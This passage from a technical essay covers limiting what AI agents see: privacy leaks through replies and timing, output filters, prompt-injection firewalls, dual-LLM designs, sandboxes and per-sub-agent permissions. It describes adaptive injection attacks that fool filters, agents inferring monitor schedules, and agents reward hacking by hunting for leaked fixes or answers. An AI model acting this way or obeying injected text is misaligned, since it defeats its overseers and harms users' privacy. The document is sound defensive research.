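Response times can also reveal data. If a calendar tool answers quickly for an empty day and slowly for a crowded one, an agent that can time its calls learns roughly how busy Dana is, even when the reply is just "no". If the agent can distinguish four speeds, the yes-or-no tool effectively has eight possible replies, each of which can reveal up to 3 bits. The operator can prevent this by making every reply take as long as the slowest, but the delay may be unacceptable for simple requests.

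### What the reader already knows

How much a reply reveals depends on what the reader already knows. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) illustrates this with a password check, which accepts or rejects a guess. If the password is a random string of 64 bits, a single check leaks about 3.5 × 10^-18 bits on average, because the answer is almost certainly a rejection, which rules out only one of about 18 quintillion candidates. If the attacker already knows enough that both answers are equally likely, the same check leaks a full bit.

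Returning only start and end times hides the reason for Dana's appointment from an assistant that knows nothing else. If the assistant has read an email in which Dana mentions seeing a cardiologist on Thursday afternoon, it can use "busy 2:30–3:30" to work out the time of the visit. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* describes the general problem for databases, where answers computed only from non-sensitive data can expose sensitive data that depends on it. Mestel's ceiling also applies here, so a 1-bit reply about the calendar leaks at most 1 bit about Dana's health or anything else connected with the calendar, but that bit may be all the assistant needs to infer the rest.

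Language models are good at this kind of inference. In *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu et al., 2026), assistants answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals on a user's behalf. Each assistant's memory included three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or low income. *InferPriv* counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without those records. A second language model, which could not see the memory, read the reply and had up to three guesses about the user.

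When the instructions warned against oversharing, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases, but the guesser still inferred it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. The replies contained requests for things such as a mini-fridge for temperature-sensitive medication, which suggests diabetes, or food with less salt, which suggests high blood pressure. These are worst-case figures, since an attribute counted as leaked if any of five replies gave it away. To correct for lucky guesses, Huang and colleagues subtracted the guesser's success rate when the memory contained no sensitive records.

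Neither giving GPT-6.1 Sol more time to reason nor removing the name of the condition from its memory consistently reduced the leaks. The guesser's first guess was right in 21.0% of cases with the name and 20.6% without it, because the records still listed things like insulin and glucose monitors. A filter that deleted "cardiology" from Dana's calendar entry but left "bring ECG results" would fail in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest withholding sensitive records that the task doesn't need, though they did not test this.

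*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that remove identifying details from text. The researchers generated medical transcripts, chatbot conversations and meeting transcripts about fictional people with realistic US demographics, choosing people whom a few details would single out. After the tools had cleaned the texts, GPT-4.1 tried to infer the removed details. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

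On average across the tools, the model re-identified 44% of people when the texts stated the details in standard form and 69% when the wording was unusual. When the texts only implied the details, the tools barely helped. The model re-identified 28% of people, compared with 32% in the untouched texts.

One of the methods rewrites a text repeatedly until a language model can no longer infer any of the attributes on a list. When the list named all 15 attributes, re-identification from plainly worded texts fell to 2%. When it named only five of them, the rate was 44%. This favors interfaces that specify what to let through, because a list of things to remove works only if its writer has thought of everything revealing. Even so, what the interface lets through can still reveal more than it states.

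An agent with web access can also look up what it doesn't know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarized the posts of 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, handles and links. An agent that could search the web correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the identifications it made were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

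Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link to their own profiles are easier to find than most. They also tested the agent on 33 partly redacted interviews with scientists, and it appeared to identify nine of the scientists, based on manual checks. A skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues, but the agent followed them up much more cheaply. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes how likes, follows and other harmless pieces of information combine in the same way to reveal a person's political leanings or daily commute.

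Operators of a minimum information interface should judge how much a reply reveals in light of everything else the agent can access. A free-or-busy map reveals less to an agent with no other tools than to one that can also search Dana's email or the web.

### Hiding information about humans

Some alignment researchers have considered a more ambitious use of withheld information: keeping an AI system from learning enough about people to manipulate them. One asked whether an overseer could limit the "logical information" an agent gains about humans, meaning information it gets by reasoning instead of observation. A sufficiently powerful agent might be able to predict a person's reactions from very few observations by thinking for long enough, so limiting its observations would not be enough.

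In the proposal, a human approves or rejects the agent's plans, such as a plan for curing cancer. Before the agent runs any computation, it must get permission from an overseer, a program that predicts better than the agent. The overseer estimates how much the result would improve its own predictions of what the human will say. If the improvement is too large, the overseer blocks the computation. Otherwise the result goes into a store that the agent can use. The hope is that the agent can't predict the human from this store, because if it could, the overseer could too, and the overseer has blocked every computation that would have made that possible.

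The researcher then found so many faults that the proposal became mainly an exercise in finding them. Several also affect ordinary limits on questions. A refusal reveals to the agent that the computation has something to do with the human. The overseer's prior knowledge also causes trouble. If the overseer can already predict the human, no result improves its predictions, so it approves everything.

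A limit on total information can also fail to stop the agent from learning which plans get a "yes". Suppose the human answers either "yes" or "no" with an explanation. The agent could become more certain about which plans get a "yes" and less certain about the explanations, so that its overall uncertainty does not fall.

Other faults come from the agent's power. An approved computation might be a superintelligent program that searches for mistakes in the overseer's estimates. As the store grows, the overseer needs more time to read it, and with more time to think, it may find that results it once considered harmless are informative. The most basic difficulty is that useful work requires some of the forbidden information, since an agent looking for a plan the human would approve has to learn what the human approves of. The researcher also suspected that an agent could manipulate people disastrously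 without modeling them in much detail.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered hiding such information from a model for a narrower purpose. He worried that a model trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. He calls this the "instrumental policy", and it could be easier to learn than honest answering. A model that knew too little about humans and its own training to make such predictions might answer honestly instead.

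Christiano thought this would fully block one route to the instrumental policy, in which the model reuses its knowledge of humans to work out what they would say. But it would do so only if the model had no information about humans, and he considered some leakage inevitable because anything people make reveals something about how they think. In another route, the model learns to translate from its own picture of the world into the human one. Hiding information doesn't block this route, because the training questions and answers already reveal enough about how humans see the world.

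More broadly, he objected that the approach resembles "security through obscurity", since safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps getting better at working things out. He preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood humans and its training well. But he did not rule the idea out, because it undermined his particular arguments for why the problem is hard, and he could imagine returning to it if everything else failed.

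A comment below the post adds that the usual measure of information doesn't apply to this problem. The measure requires a secret that could have been different, as Dana's calendar could have been, but nobody can repeat the training process in worlds where humans are different.

These objections apply less to the facts an interface would withhold from a deployed agent. Such an agent has usually learned from a vast amount of human writing, so no interface could hide from it what people are like. The time of the next log review is easier to hide, provided it is hard to guess. An agent could work out from a few old calendar entries that reviews happen every Friday at 10:00, but those entries wouldn't help it predict the hour if the operator picked it at random each week.

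## Narrowing a tool's output before the model reads it

Most tools return whole files, records or web pages regardless of the task. An operator can reduce what the agent receives without changing the tool, by adding a filter that removes or transforms part of the output before the agent reads it.

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined how a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, while fixing bugs in real software. Commands that read files and directories took 76.1% of them, running programs took 12.1% and editing took 11.8%. Much of that reading may be necessary. The follow-up, *SWE-Pruner Pro* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), gives a better guide to the excess. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label about 155,000 lines of tool output, and the model marked roughly 30% as worth keeping. Unless the rest is removed,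 it stays in the agent's context for every later step, so the developer pays for it repeatedly.

Excess output becomes a privacy problem when the agent passes it on. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, call this "data over-exposure" and define it over the data that the agent retrieved from a tool:

over-exposed data = data sent on − (data the user specified + data the recipient needs)

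In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of the latest payment. The file-reading tool returns the full transaction record, and the agent also sends the auditor the card number and security code. AgentRaft finds such cases by mapping which tools can feed one another, writing requests that should trigger each chain of tools, and recording what the agent sends at the end. Several language models then vote on which fields were unnecessary. In a test environment built from 6,675 real tools, 57.07% of the chains sent unnecessary data, and 65.42% of all data fields sent were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues wrote the requests to provoke leaks, so these figures are better evidence of how easily such combinations of tools leak than of how often they leak in everyday use.

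*ToolMinimize* intercepts each outgoing tool call and deletes, generalizes or replaces details that the receiving tool doesn't need. If a user asks about the weather near their oncologist, the weather service gets "New York, NY" instead of the address of a cancer hospital. In a small study of three older models, 81–88% of tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data by default, and 36–76% still did even with instructions to share less. Across 307 calls, *ToolMinimize* lowered a measure of privacy loss by 81–92%, and every call remained valid. But unlike a filter on tool output, it acts after the agent has read the hospital's name and any hostile text in the output, and the agent can still mention the name elsewhere.

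### Fixed rules at the server

The simplest filter removes the same fields every time. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) specifies a gateway, a server that handles all of an agent's requests to business applications. The gateway fetches the full record, looks up the operator's policy for that agent, and returns the record without the forbidden fields. The policy can also limit which records the agent may read and how many days one query may cover. The operator picks the fields and the agent can't change the choice, unlike in ordinary field selection on the web, where the caller picks them.

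OpenPort also recommends telling the agent what is missing. It describes the filter as a function with two results:

Present(record, policy) → (reduced record, list of removed fields)

For Dana's budget review, an assistant might receive "1:00–2:00" and a list naming the title, attendees and notes as removed fields. The list lets the assistant tell the user what it isn't allowed to see. Otherwise, it might conclude that the meeting has no title or that the tool is broken, much as a program can misread OpenBSD's "file does not exist". The gateway also writes the names of the removed fields, but not their values, to an audit log so people can later check what it withheld.

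The list can reveal information, just as a refusal can. If a field called "medical details" is listed only when an entry has one, the assistant learns from the list that Dana's 2:30 appointment is medical. OpenPort calls for "non-sensitive identifiers" in the list, and it separately forbids the gateway from advertising fields that the agent may not use. The operator therefore has to decide which fields are harmless to mention.

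A fixed rule doesn't interpret language, so no text in a record can make it let a forbidden field through. For the same reason, it can't evaluate the contents of a permitted field. A policy that allows titles lets through "Cardiology follow-up" along with any instruction an attacker has put in a title.

The policy is also set for each connection rather than each task, so an assistant that needs titles on Tuesday to prepare an agenda will also receive them on Monday, when it only has to find a free hour. Zhu and colleagues list overly broad settings among the threats to their design, and they don't claim to protect against a malicious administrator. They evaluated whether software follows the specification, but not how well agents work with fewer fields.

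### Filtering by the agent's question

SWE-Pruner adapts the filter to the task by having the agent state what it is looking for. It works in five steps:

1. The agent calls a familiar command, such as "cat" to print a file or "grep" to search for text, and fills in an extra field with a complete question, such as "How is authentication handled?"
2. The command runs as usual, and the filter intercepts its output, which is often thousands of lines long.
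3. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the question and the output together and gives each token a relevance score.
4. The filter averages the scores within each line and keeps the line if the average is above a set threshold.
5. The agent receives only the lines that the filter kept.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a line has four tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The average is 0.35, so the filter drops the line even though one token scored 0.9. Dropping whole lines keeps the remaining code readable, whereas deleting individual tokens can break its syntax.

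No existing collection of code had the relevant lines marked, so Wang and colleagues created one to train the small model. A larger model wrote questions about pieces of code from GitHub and marked the lines that answered them. Another model then discarded poor examples, leaving 61,184.

They tested the filter on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent has to fix.

| Model | Solved without the filter | Solved with it | Average rounds | Tokens | Cost |
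|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 353 (70.6%) | 360 (72.0%) | 51.0 → 41.7 | 23.1% fewer | 26.8% lower |
| GLM 4.6 | 277 (55.4%) | 283 (56.6%) | 49.3 → 36.6 | 38.3% fewer | 36.4% lower |

Six or seven extra solutions out of 500 could easily be chance. The savings are much larger and came without any visible loss of ability. Wang and colleagues think the agents needed fewer rounds because they located problems more precisely and reread fewer files.

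The pattern was different when agents answered questions about three code repositories. GLM 4.6 took 29–41% more rounds with the filter, apparently because it opened more files before answering, though it still used 29–54% fewer tokens. An agent that receives less from each request may make more requests, so an operator who wants to limit what the agent learns has to look at the whole session, as with repeated yes-or-no questions about a calendar.

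SWE-Pruner saves money but doesn't enforce a limit on what the agent reads, because the question is optional. An agent that leaves it out gets the full output. Wang and colleagues made the question optional so that existing agents would keep working, and the effect is the same as making a Wish List optional. The agent could also ask a question so broad that most lines count as relevant.

An operator could make the design enforce a limit on what the agent reads by requiring the question, removing every unfiltered route to the files, and having something outside the agent judge whether the question fits the task. But the agents in these tests could always reread a file in full if the filter had dropped something important. An enforced limit would remove that option, so agents might solve fewer tasks.

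Filtering by relevance also does not reliably remove sensitive information. The small model learned which lines help answer a question, but it was not trained to remove secrets. If the question were how a program connects to its database, the model would probably keep the line with the password.

SWE-Pruner Pro removes both the question and the separate model. It found that an agent's internal activations while reading a tool's output already differ between lines worth keeping and lines it can discard. A simple classifier trained on those activations scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SWE-Pruner Pro then trained a small add-on to decide whether to keep each line.

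On three tests that involved only reading, the add-on cut token use by up to 39%, and quality stayed close to the unfiltered agent's. The original SWE-Pruner, retested on the same models, cut it by between 0% and 33%. With one of the models, Qwen3-Coder-Next, SWE-Pruner also lowered the scores for answers about code by 0.24 to 0.38 points on a ten-point scale.

The newer version, though, is worse at limiting what an agent learns. The agent declares nothing and reads the full output before choosing its next action, and the shortened output replaces the original only at the following step. By then the agent could have copied a password into a tool call or obeyed an injected instruction. The method also requires access to the model's internal activations, so a developer using another company's closed model could not normally add it.

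### A separate model that selects what to pass on

Another model can select what the agent reads, instead of the agent itself. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version for assistants that hold a user's personal details and deal with outside businesses. A model called the minimizer receives the user's task and all the user's data, and returns the items appropriate to share for that task. A second model then talks to the business with access to only those items. The minimizer finishes before the business sends anything, so the business's messages can't influence the selection.

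The design responds to an attack that Bagdasarian and colleagues call context hijacking, in which the business invents circumstances that would justify disclosure. In one example, a restaurant taking a booking claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the assistant reveals everything, including the user's age.

The test used invented user profiles and tasks such as booking a table or arranging a job interview. A single assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the inappropriate facts when the business asked plainly, but only 45.2% under attack. Adding the minimizer raised these figures to 97.2% and 96.7%. It also made the assistant less helpful, reducing the share of appropriate facts it supplied in response to plain questions from 98.9% to 88.7%. With GPT-4, the assistant with the minimizer withheld only 86.8% of the inappropriate facts under attack, because the business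 could still extract whatever the minimizer had wrongly let through.

The minimizer left out far fewer inappropriate facts when the task description was vague. It left out 94.3% of them when the task was to get a movie recommendation for tonight, but 34.8% when it was given only the broad category "recommend". Across eight tasks the average fell from 89.6% to 56.9%, although it stayed at 100% for a doctor's appointment. A declaration in ordinary language therefore has to be specific to be of much use.

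These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably sort the facts better. But no model can recover a purpose that the description leaves out. The test also depends on contestable labels, most of which came from Gemini Ultra itself. One label lists vacation preferences as appropriate to share in a job interview, on the grounds that the employer may need to plan shifts.

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar "Data Minimizer" in a larger system called AgentSandbox. A long-lived agent keeps the user's profile. For each task, the system creates a temporary agent, gives it the data the minimizer selects, and shuts it down afterward. A firewall checks everything that passes between the temporary agent and outside services.

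Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the material an agent reads while it does banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. Averaged over the four areas, the attacks succeeded in 44% of attempts against an unprotected GPT-4o agent and in 4% with AgentSandbox. Without attacks, the agent completed 84% of tasks unprotected and 82% with AgentSandbox. The researchers tested only the whole system, so the minimizer's contribution is unknown. The firewall may well account for most of the improvement, because it forces incoming content into a fixed format.

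*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) filters the output of every tool call with a "tool-output firewall". This is a language model that receives the user's request and the raw output, then rewrites the output to remove anything that looks like an injected instruction. On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, the firewall cut the attack success rate from 57.7% to zero. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 74.1% of its tasks with the firewall and 83.0% without it. The researchers examined nine tasks that had become less reliable. The firewall had removed necessary information in only two of them, and in the other seven the agent had the information but made a mistake.

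They also built a filter for what the agent sends to its tools, similar in purpose to ToolMinimize. On its own, this filter let 18.2% of attacks succeed. Adding it to the output firewall, which already stopped every attack, lowered task completion to 58.4%.

The success rate was zero partly because the benchmark's attacks were weak. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked their own firewall in AgentDojo's messaging tasks. They first disguised the malicious instruction as trustworthy background data, sometimes next to an obvious decoy for the firewall to catch. If that failed, a language model that knew about the defense revised the attack over ten rounds. Together these methods succeeded 30% of the time.

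A determined attacker can therefore mislead the filter. The filter has to read the hostile text to judge it, and it can't separate instructions from data any more reliably than the agent can. A misled filter without tools can't send an email, but it can pass along the attacker's instructions, leave out an important fact or state a false one, and the agent has no independent way to check its output. AirGapAgent avoids this problem by assuming that the user's own data is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for a profile the user typed in, but not for an inbox, which is full of text written by other people.

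Removing hostile text is different from removing unnecessary information. "Cardiology, 2:30" contains no instruction, so a firewall that looks only for attacks would pass it on even if the agent didn't need it. The filter in *CausalArmor* (2026) is designed to strip out instructions and also to keep "only the factual data that is relevant to the user's original request". *ORBIT* (2026) describes a variant in which the filter summarizes everything except the plain facts the agent needs, such as filenames and numbers, which it copies word for word. But the summary is free text, so a misled filter can still write an instruction into it.

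### Restricting the answer to numbers and listed options

A stricter design lets no free text from untrusted sources reach the model that makes decisions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the idea behind such defenses as ensuring that an agent does not base its decisions on untrusted data. Many of them build on programmer Simon Willison's "dual-LLM pattern", which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) summarizes. A planner model calls tools but never reads untrusted content. A second, isolated model reads that content but has no tools and can only return values.

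If the planner can't see those values, it can't use them to make decisions. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets it see four kinds: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and one option from a list the designer wrote in advance. If the values are few and short, they have no room for a new instruction.

One of their examples resembles the problem of meeting Dana. An agent arranges a meeting by email, and the other person's replies may contain an attack. The isolated reader turns the replies into a list of suggested times, each chosen from a fixed set of slots. The planner, which can see the user's calendar but not the emails, compares the times with the calendar and either proposes others or books the meeting. The reader also supplies the place and description as a sealed value, which the software copies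 into the calendar entry without showing it to the planner. If an attacker writes an email demanding the user's private appointments, only the reader sees it, and the reader can't access the calendar or pass the demand to the planner.

Fixing a bug is harder to fit into this form because bug reports are mostly prose. Jacob and colleagues have the reader return the type of bug, the likely size of the repair, and numbers that identify the suspicious files and lines. Another model, which has not seen the report, uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks the best plan by returning its number. The agent then repairs the code without reading the report.

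For an online shopping agent, the reader gives each customer review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews.

Attack success fell to zero in all three cases, as the design guarantees. Jacob and colleagues call the remaining performance "strong, non-trivial utility". The shopping task is hard even for the unprotected agent, which fully met only 21.8% of the requests.

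An attacker can still make the reader return false values, which Jacob and colleagues exclude from their guarantee. The reader might report that Dana suggested Friday at 3:00 when she did not, or give a terrible product a 10. Taking the median limits the effect of one dishonest review, but not of fifty. If a single value triggers an important action, such as a "true" that approves a payment, the attacker may only need to falsify that value.

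The range of each value also affects how much it can reveal. A whole-number score from 0 to 10 can reveal at most about 3.5 bits, but a whole number with no upper limit could encode an entire paragraph. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent coded messages. An operator concerned about privacy should also limit the size of numbers.

### Handling values by reference

Often an agent needs to move data without knowing what it says. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents a system called FIDES that keeps such data in named variables and shows the planner only the names. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the three latest emails, sent to a colleague:

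1. The planner calls the email tool. FIDES stores the result and tells the planner that it is in "#read_emails_0".
2. The planner asks an isolated model to summarize "#read_emails_0". FIDES stores the summary under another name.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool and gives the name of the summary as the text to send. FIDES inserts the actual words when it runs the tool.

The planner completes the task without learning anything about what the emails say. It can do this because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain, a property the FIDES paper calls data independence. FIDES labels each piece of data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and hides a result only if reading it would make the planner's context more confidential or less trustworthy.

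When the next step does depend on the contents, the planner can have the isolated model answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The operator can set a policy that allows an important action to depend on a yes or no from an untrusted email, but not on free text. The planner can also read the variable directly, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as influenced by untrusted text and can block it from sending messages or taking other consequential actions.

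With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When the policies applied to both planners, a GPT-4o agent completed 8% more tasks with FIDES than with an ordinary planner, and an agent using OpenAI's o1 completed 16% more. An ordinary planner reads everything, so the policies soon block its actions. With the policies turned off, some attacks got through, and FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the ordinary planner, which is roughly the loss caused by its added complexity. The protection therefore comes from the policy checks, and hiding data mainly lets more tasks pass them.

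CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), has the planner write a complete program from the user's request before any untrusted data arrives. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes CaMeL as a refinement of the dual-LLM pattern. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that because the plan is fixed, untrusted content can affect what happens only through the values the program computes with.

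Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite published results in which no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 53.6% of the tasks without attacks. Their own unprotected agent completed 83.0%, but the comparison is rough because they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results. They also found that CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent.

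Even a fixed program can leak information through the steps it skips. Suppose a program sets a note to "proceed" and changes it to "postpone" only if Dana's private calendar contains a medical appointment. If there is none, the second instruction never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the note as private, but anyone who reads "proceed" learns that Dana has no such appointment. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies this gap in CaMeL, and *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds a similar leak in its formal model of dual-LLM agents.

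FIDES has a related limit. Someone who sees which tools an agent calls may be able to infer what it read. Its designers accept this risk because preventing such inference completely would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after a tool reads something private.

Agents can also keep data out of their context by writing code to call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. A script might fetch a spreadsheet with a thousand invoices, count the overdue ones and print only that number for the model to read. But the agent writes the script and could have it print the whole spreadsheet. Like SWE-Pruner, this arrangement saves tokens but doesn't restrict what the model can read unless the operator also limits what the script may return.

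### Tasks that need the text itself

Some tasks don't fit any of these restricted forms. The FIDES paper gives the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The agent has to read the list to know what to do, and the items could call for almost any tool, so a designer can't write a set of permitted answers that covers them all. The same is true of replying to the arguments in a letter, investigating an unfamiliar error message, or doing research in which each page suggests the next search.

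In such cases the operator can let the planner read the text and restrict what it does afterward, or put a filter between them and accept that the text could mislead the filter. Narrowing works much better for tasks whose possible answers are known in advance, such as choosing a time, sorting messages into folders or comparing prices. Many requests combine both kinds of task. For example, an agent can choose a meeting time from listed slots and copy the agenda by reference, but it can't advise the user on whether the agenda makes sense without reading it.

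Hiding data from the planner also doesn't limit what other people receive. In AgentRaft's example, a planner that passed the transaction record to the auditor by reference would send the card number without having read it, so it couldn't catch the mistake. To avoid this, the planner could request the payment date and amount separately and send only those. Otherwise the operator also needs a check on outgoing data, like the one ToolMinimize provides.

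## Limiting what an agent sees of files and system state

A filter can narrow what a calendar tool returns, but many agents also have a terminal, which isn't designed to return only what a task needs. The agent enters commands in a shell, the program that runs them, and reads the output. Even without a calendar tool, it could learn about Dana's Thursday plans from a synchronized calendar file, a saved email or a log.

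### What a terminal shows

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a time-zone bug in a scheduling program, and the agent runs on the developer's computer under the developer's account. The agent needs the program's source code and a way to run it, but the account lets it see much more.

| What the agent can read | What it can disclose |
|---|---|
| Directory listings | File names, sizes and dates; a folder called "Layoffs March" is informative even unopened |
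| File contents | Personal documents, saved passwords and the developer's other projects |
| Environment variables, the settings that programs receive when they start | Often the access keys for databases and online services |
| Running processes | Which programs are open, including any that monitor the agent, and sometimes passwords in the commands that started them |
| Logs | What users did and when, and how closely the operator records the agent's own actions |
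| The clock | Whether anyone is likely to be at work, and how long remains until a scheduled review |
| Version history | Earlier states of the code and, in some tests of agents, later ones |
| Test files | The results that the developer or the grader expects |

Secrets in version history are easy to overlook. Programmers usually keep code in a Git repository, which stores a snapshot, called a commit, each time they record a change. If a programmer deletes a password from the code, the older commits still contain it. GitGuardian, a security company, points out that a reader can even use a commit message such as "remove client secret" to find where the secret was.

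Minor details can be revealing too. *RepoClean* (2026), which tests whether agents can clean up obsolete code, standardizes the dates on the files it gives the agent so that they can't serve as clues. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, describes an agent that had to fix an old bug in a program called jq. The bug did not occur in a newer copy of jq that happened to be on the machine, so the agent inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that agents had discovered the answer to a hacking exercise in an accidentally included configuration file.

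### Mounts, accounts and brokers

The most direct restriction is to build an environment that contains only the declared files. The operator lists the folders the task needs and starts a container, an isolated environment with its own file tree. The operator then mounts those folders, which makes them appear inside the container as read-only or writable, and starts the agent there. The agent can't see any other folder on the computer. Unlike OpenBSD's unveil, the restriction also covers every new program the agent starts. But the agent can still see the container's own system files and installed programs, like the copy of jq, and everything inside each mounted folder.

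Running the agent under a separate user account is a simple way to limit which files it can read. The operating system checks the account's permissions whenever a program opens a file, so the agent can't read the developer's private documents. It may still see files that all users can read and, on many systems, the list of running processes. A virtual machine, which simulates a whole computer, has its own process list, logs and clock. It takes more memory and maintenance than a separate account, and the operator still has to decide what to copy into it.

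Access keys need different treatment because an agent often needs to use a service but doesn't need to know the key. A broker, a program outside the agent's environment, can hold the key. The broker checks each request from the agent against the operator's rules, adds the key, forwards the request to the service and returns the reply. An agent misled by injected text then has no key to leak. It could still misuse the service through the broker, so the rules must also limit which requests the broker forwards.

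### Separate permissions for each sub-agent

Coding agents often delegate parts of a task to sub-agents, which are separate model sessions with their own contexts. One policy for the whole task must allow everything that any of them needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, present a system called CapScope that gives each sub-agent its own permissions:

1. Before any agent reads the repository, a language model sees the developer's request and the project's file names, but not the contents, and proposes which files and commands the task will need.
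2. Ordinary software checks the proposal and freezes it as the ceiling for the task.
3. When the main agent delegates a subtask, it asks for permissions on the sub-agent's behalf. The software grants only those within the ceiling.
4. The software checks every tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it, and refuses anything they don't cover.

Suppose one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. The test output contains an attacker's instruction to change the program's signing key. The sub-agent that runs the tests reads the instruction but has no permission to edit, so the software blocks the change if the sub-agent attempts it.

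Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements, with 75 runs each, on five small Python repairs. They planted instructions in five kinds of places, such as documentation and test output. The attack succeeded in 47 runs without restrictions, 46 with a fixed list of forbidden actions, 33 with a policy written for the task but shared by all the agents, and 3 with CapScope. The agents completed 72 repairs without restrictions and 68 with CapScope. In two of CapScope's seven failures, the ceiling had left out permission to edit the file that needed fixing. Runs with CapScope took 316 seconds on average, compared with 145 without restrictions, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions.

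The results cover one fairly small model and short tasks. They also concern what agents did rather than what they learned, since every sub-agent could read the repository by default. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope is "not a confidentiality mechanism".

### Why a shell weakens a declaration

CapScope's read permissions apply to its dedicated file-reading tool. The shell also accepts common commands for listing and searching files, and these may be used outside the permitted folder. An agent whose declaration covers only the scheduling program could therefore learn what else is on the computer.

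Stricter checks on the text of each command would not fully solve this, because the text doesn't determine what the command will read. "Run the tests" names no file, yet it starts project code that can open any file the account is allowed to open. A command can also take file names from another program's output, so those names don't exist until it runs. CapScope splits compound commands and checks each part, which catches an undeclared second command but can't show what a permitted program will do. Christodorescu and colleagues attribute the broader difficulty to the lack of a fixed program to analyze, since an agent in effect writes new programs as it works.

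The limit therefore has to apply when a program tries to open a file, whatever command started the program. Mounts, user accounts and virtual machines all enforce limits this way. An agent with a shell effectively has access to everything inside the environment where the shell runs, even if its written list declares much less.

The operating system can't determine why an agent opens a file, either. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) counted searches of installed packages as a possible sign that an agent was looking for a leaked answer. But in one task involving a program that failed to build, the same searches were ordinary engineering. An operator could replace the shell with a few fixed commands, such as one that runs the tests and returns only the names of the failures. That restores a meaningful declaration, but the agent can no longer investigate a problem in ways the operator didn't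 anticipate.

### Agents that work from screenshots

Some agents operate ordinary applications through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. If such an agent checks whether Dana is free at four, the screenshot may show the whole week, the titles of every appointment, the names of open browser tabs and a message that has just arrived. An uncompressed image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels can carry about 50 million bits, while a yes-or-no answer needs only 1. Most of that capacity encodes irrelevant colors and shapes, but a screenful of text is still far more than the task needs, and any of the text could contain an injected instruction.

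The operator can reduce this by giving the agent a separate desktop with one application open, or by cropping each image to that application's window. Neither hides the other appointments in the calendar. Hiding them would require a component between the screen and the agent that masks parts of the image. It could cover whatever it recognizes as sensitive, or everything except the regions the task needs. The RAT-Bench results on text favor the second approach, since removing listed details left many people identifiable. But a mask that covers a button or a warning could make the agent click in the wrong place. Minim's need-to-know rule avoids image recognition because it works on a structured description of the screen, from which a filter can drop individual elements.

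Clicks and keystrokes are also a poor basis for security rules, because the same click can open a calendar or delete it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for browser agents that checks the messages between the browser and the website instead. In their example, an agent has to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers manage code. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, and do nothing else there. Rules about web messages can express this limit, with help from the website's developers, who know what each message does. Such rules can keep a page from loading, but the agent sees all of a permitted page unless something also masks the image.

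### Visible, read-only and hidden tests

Most measurements of how hiding state changes an agent's behavior come from coding, where automatic tests decide whether the agent has succeeded. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests so that no honest solution could pass. The "one-off" version changed one expected result, so a function might have to return 5 to pass when the written instructions required 4. The "conflicting" version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The researchers told agents to follow the written instructions and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated.

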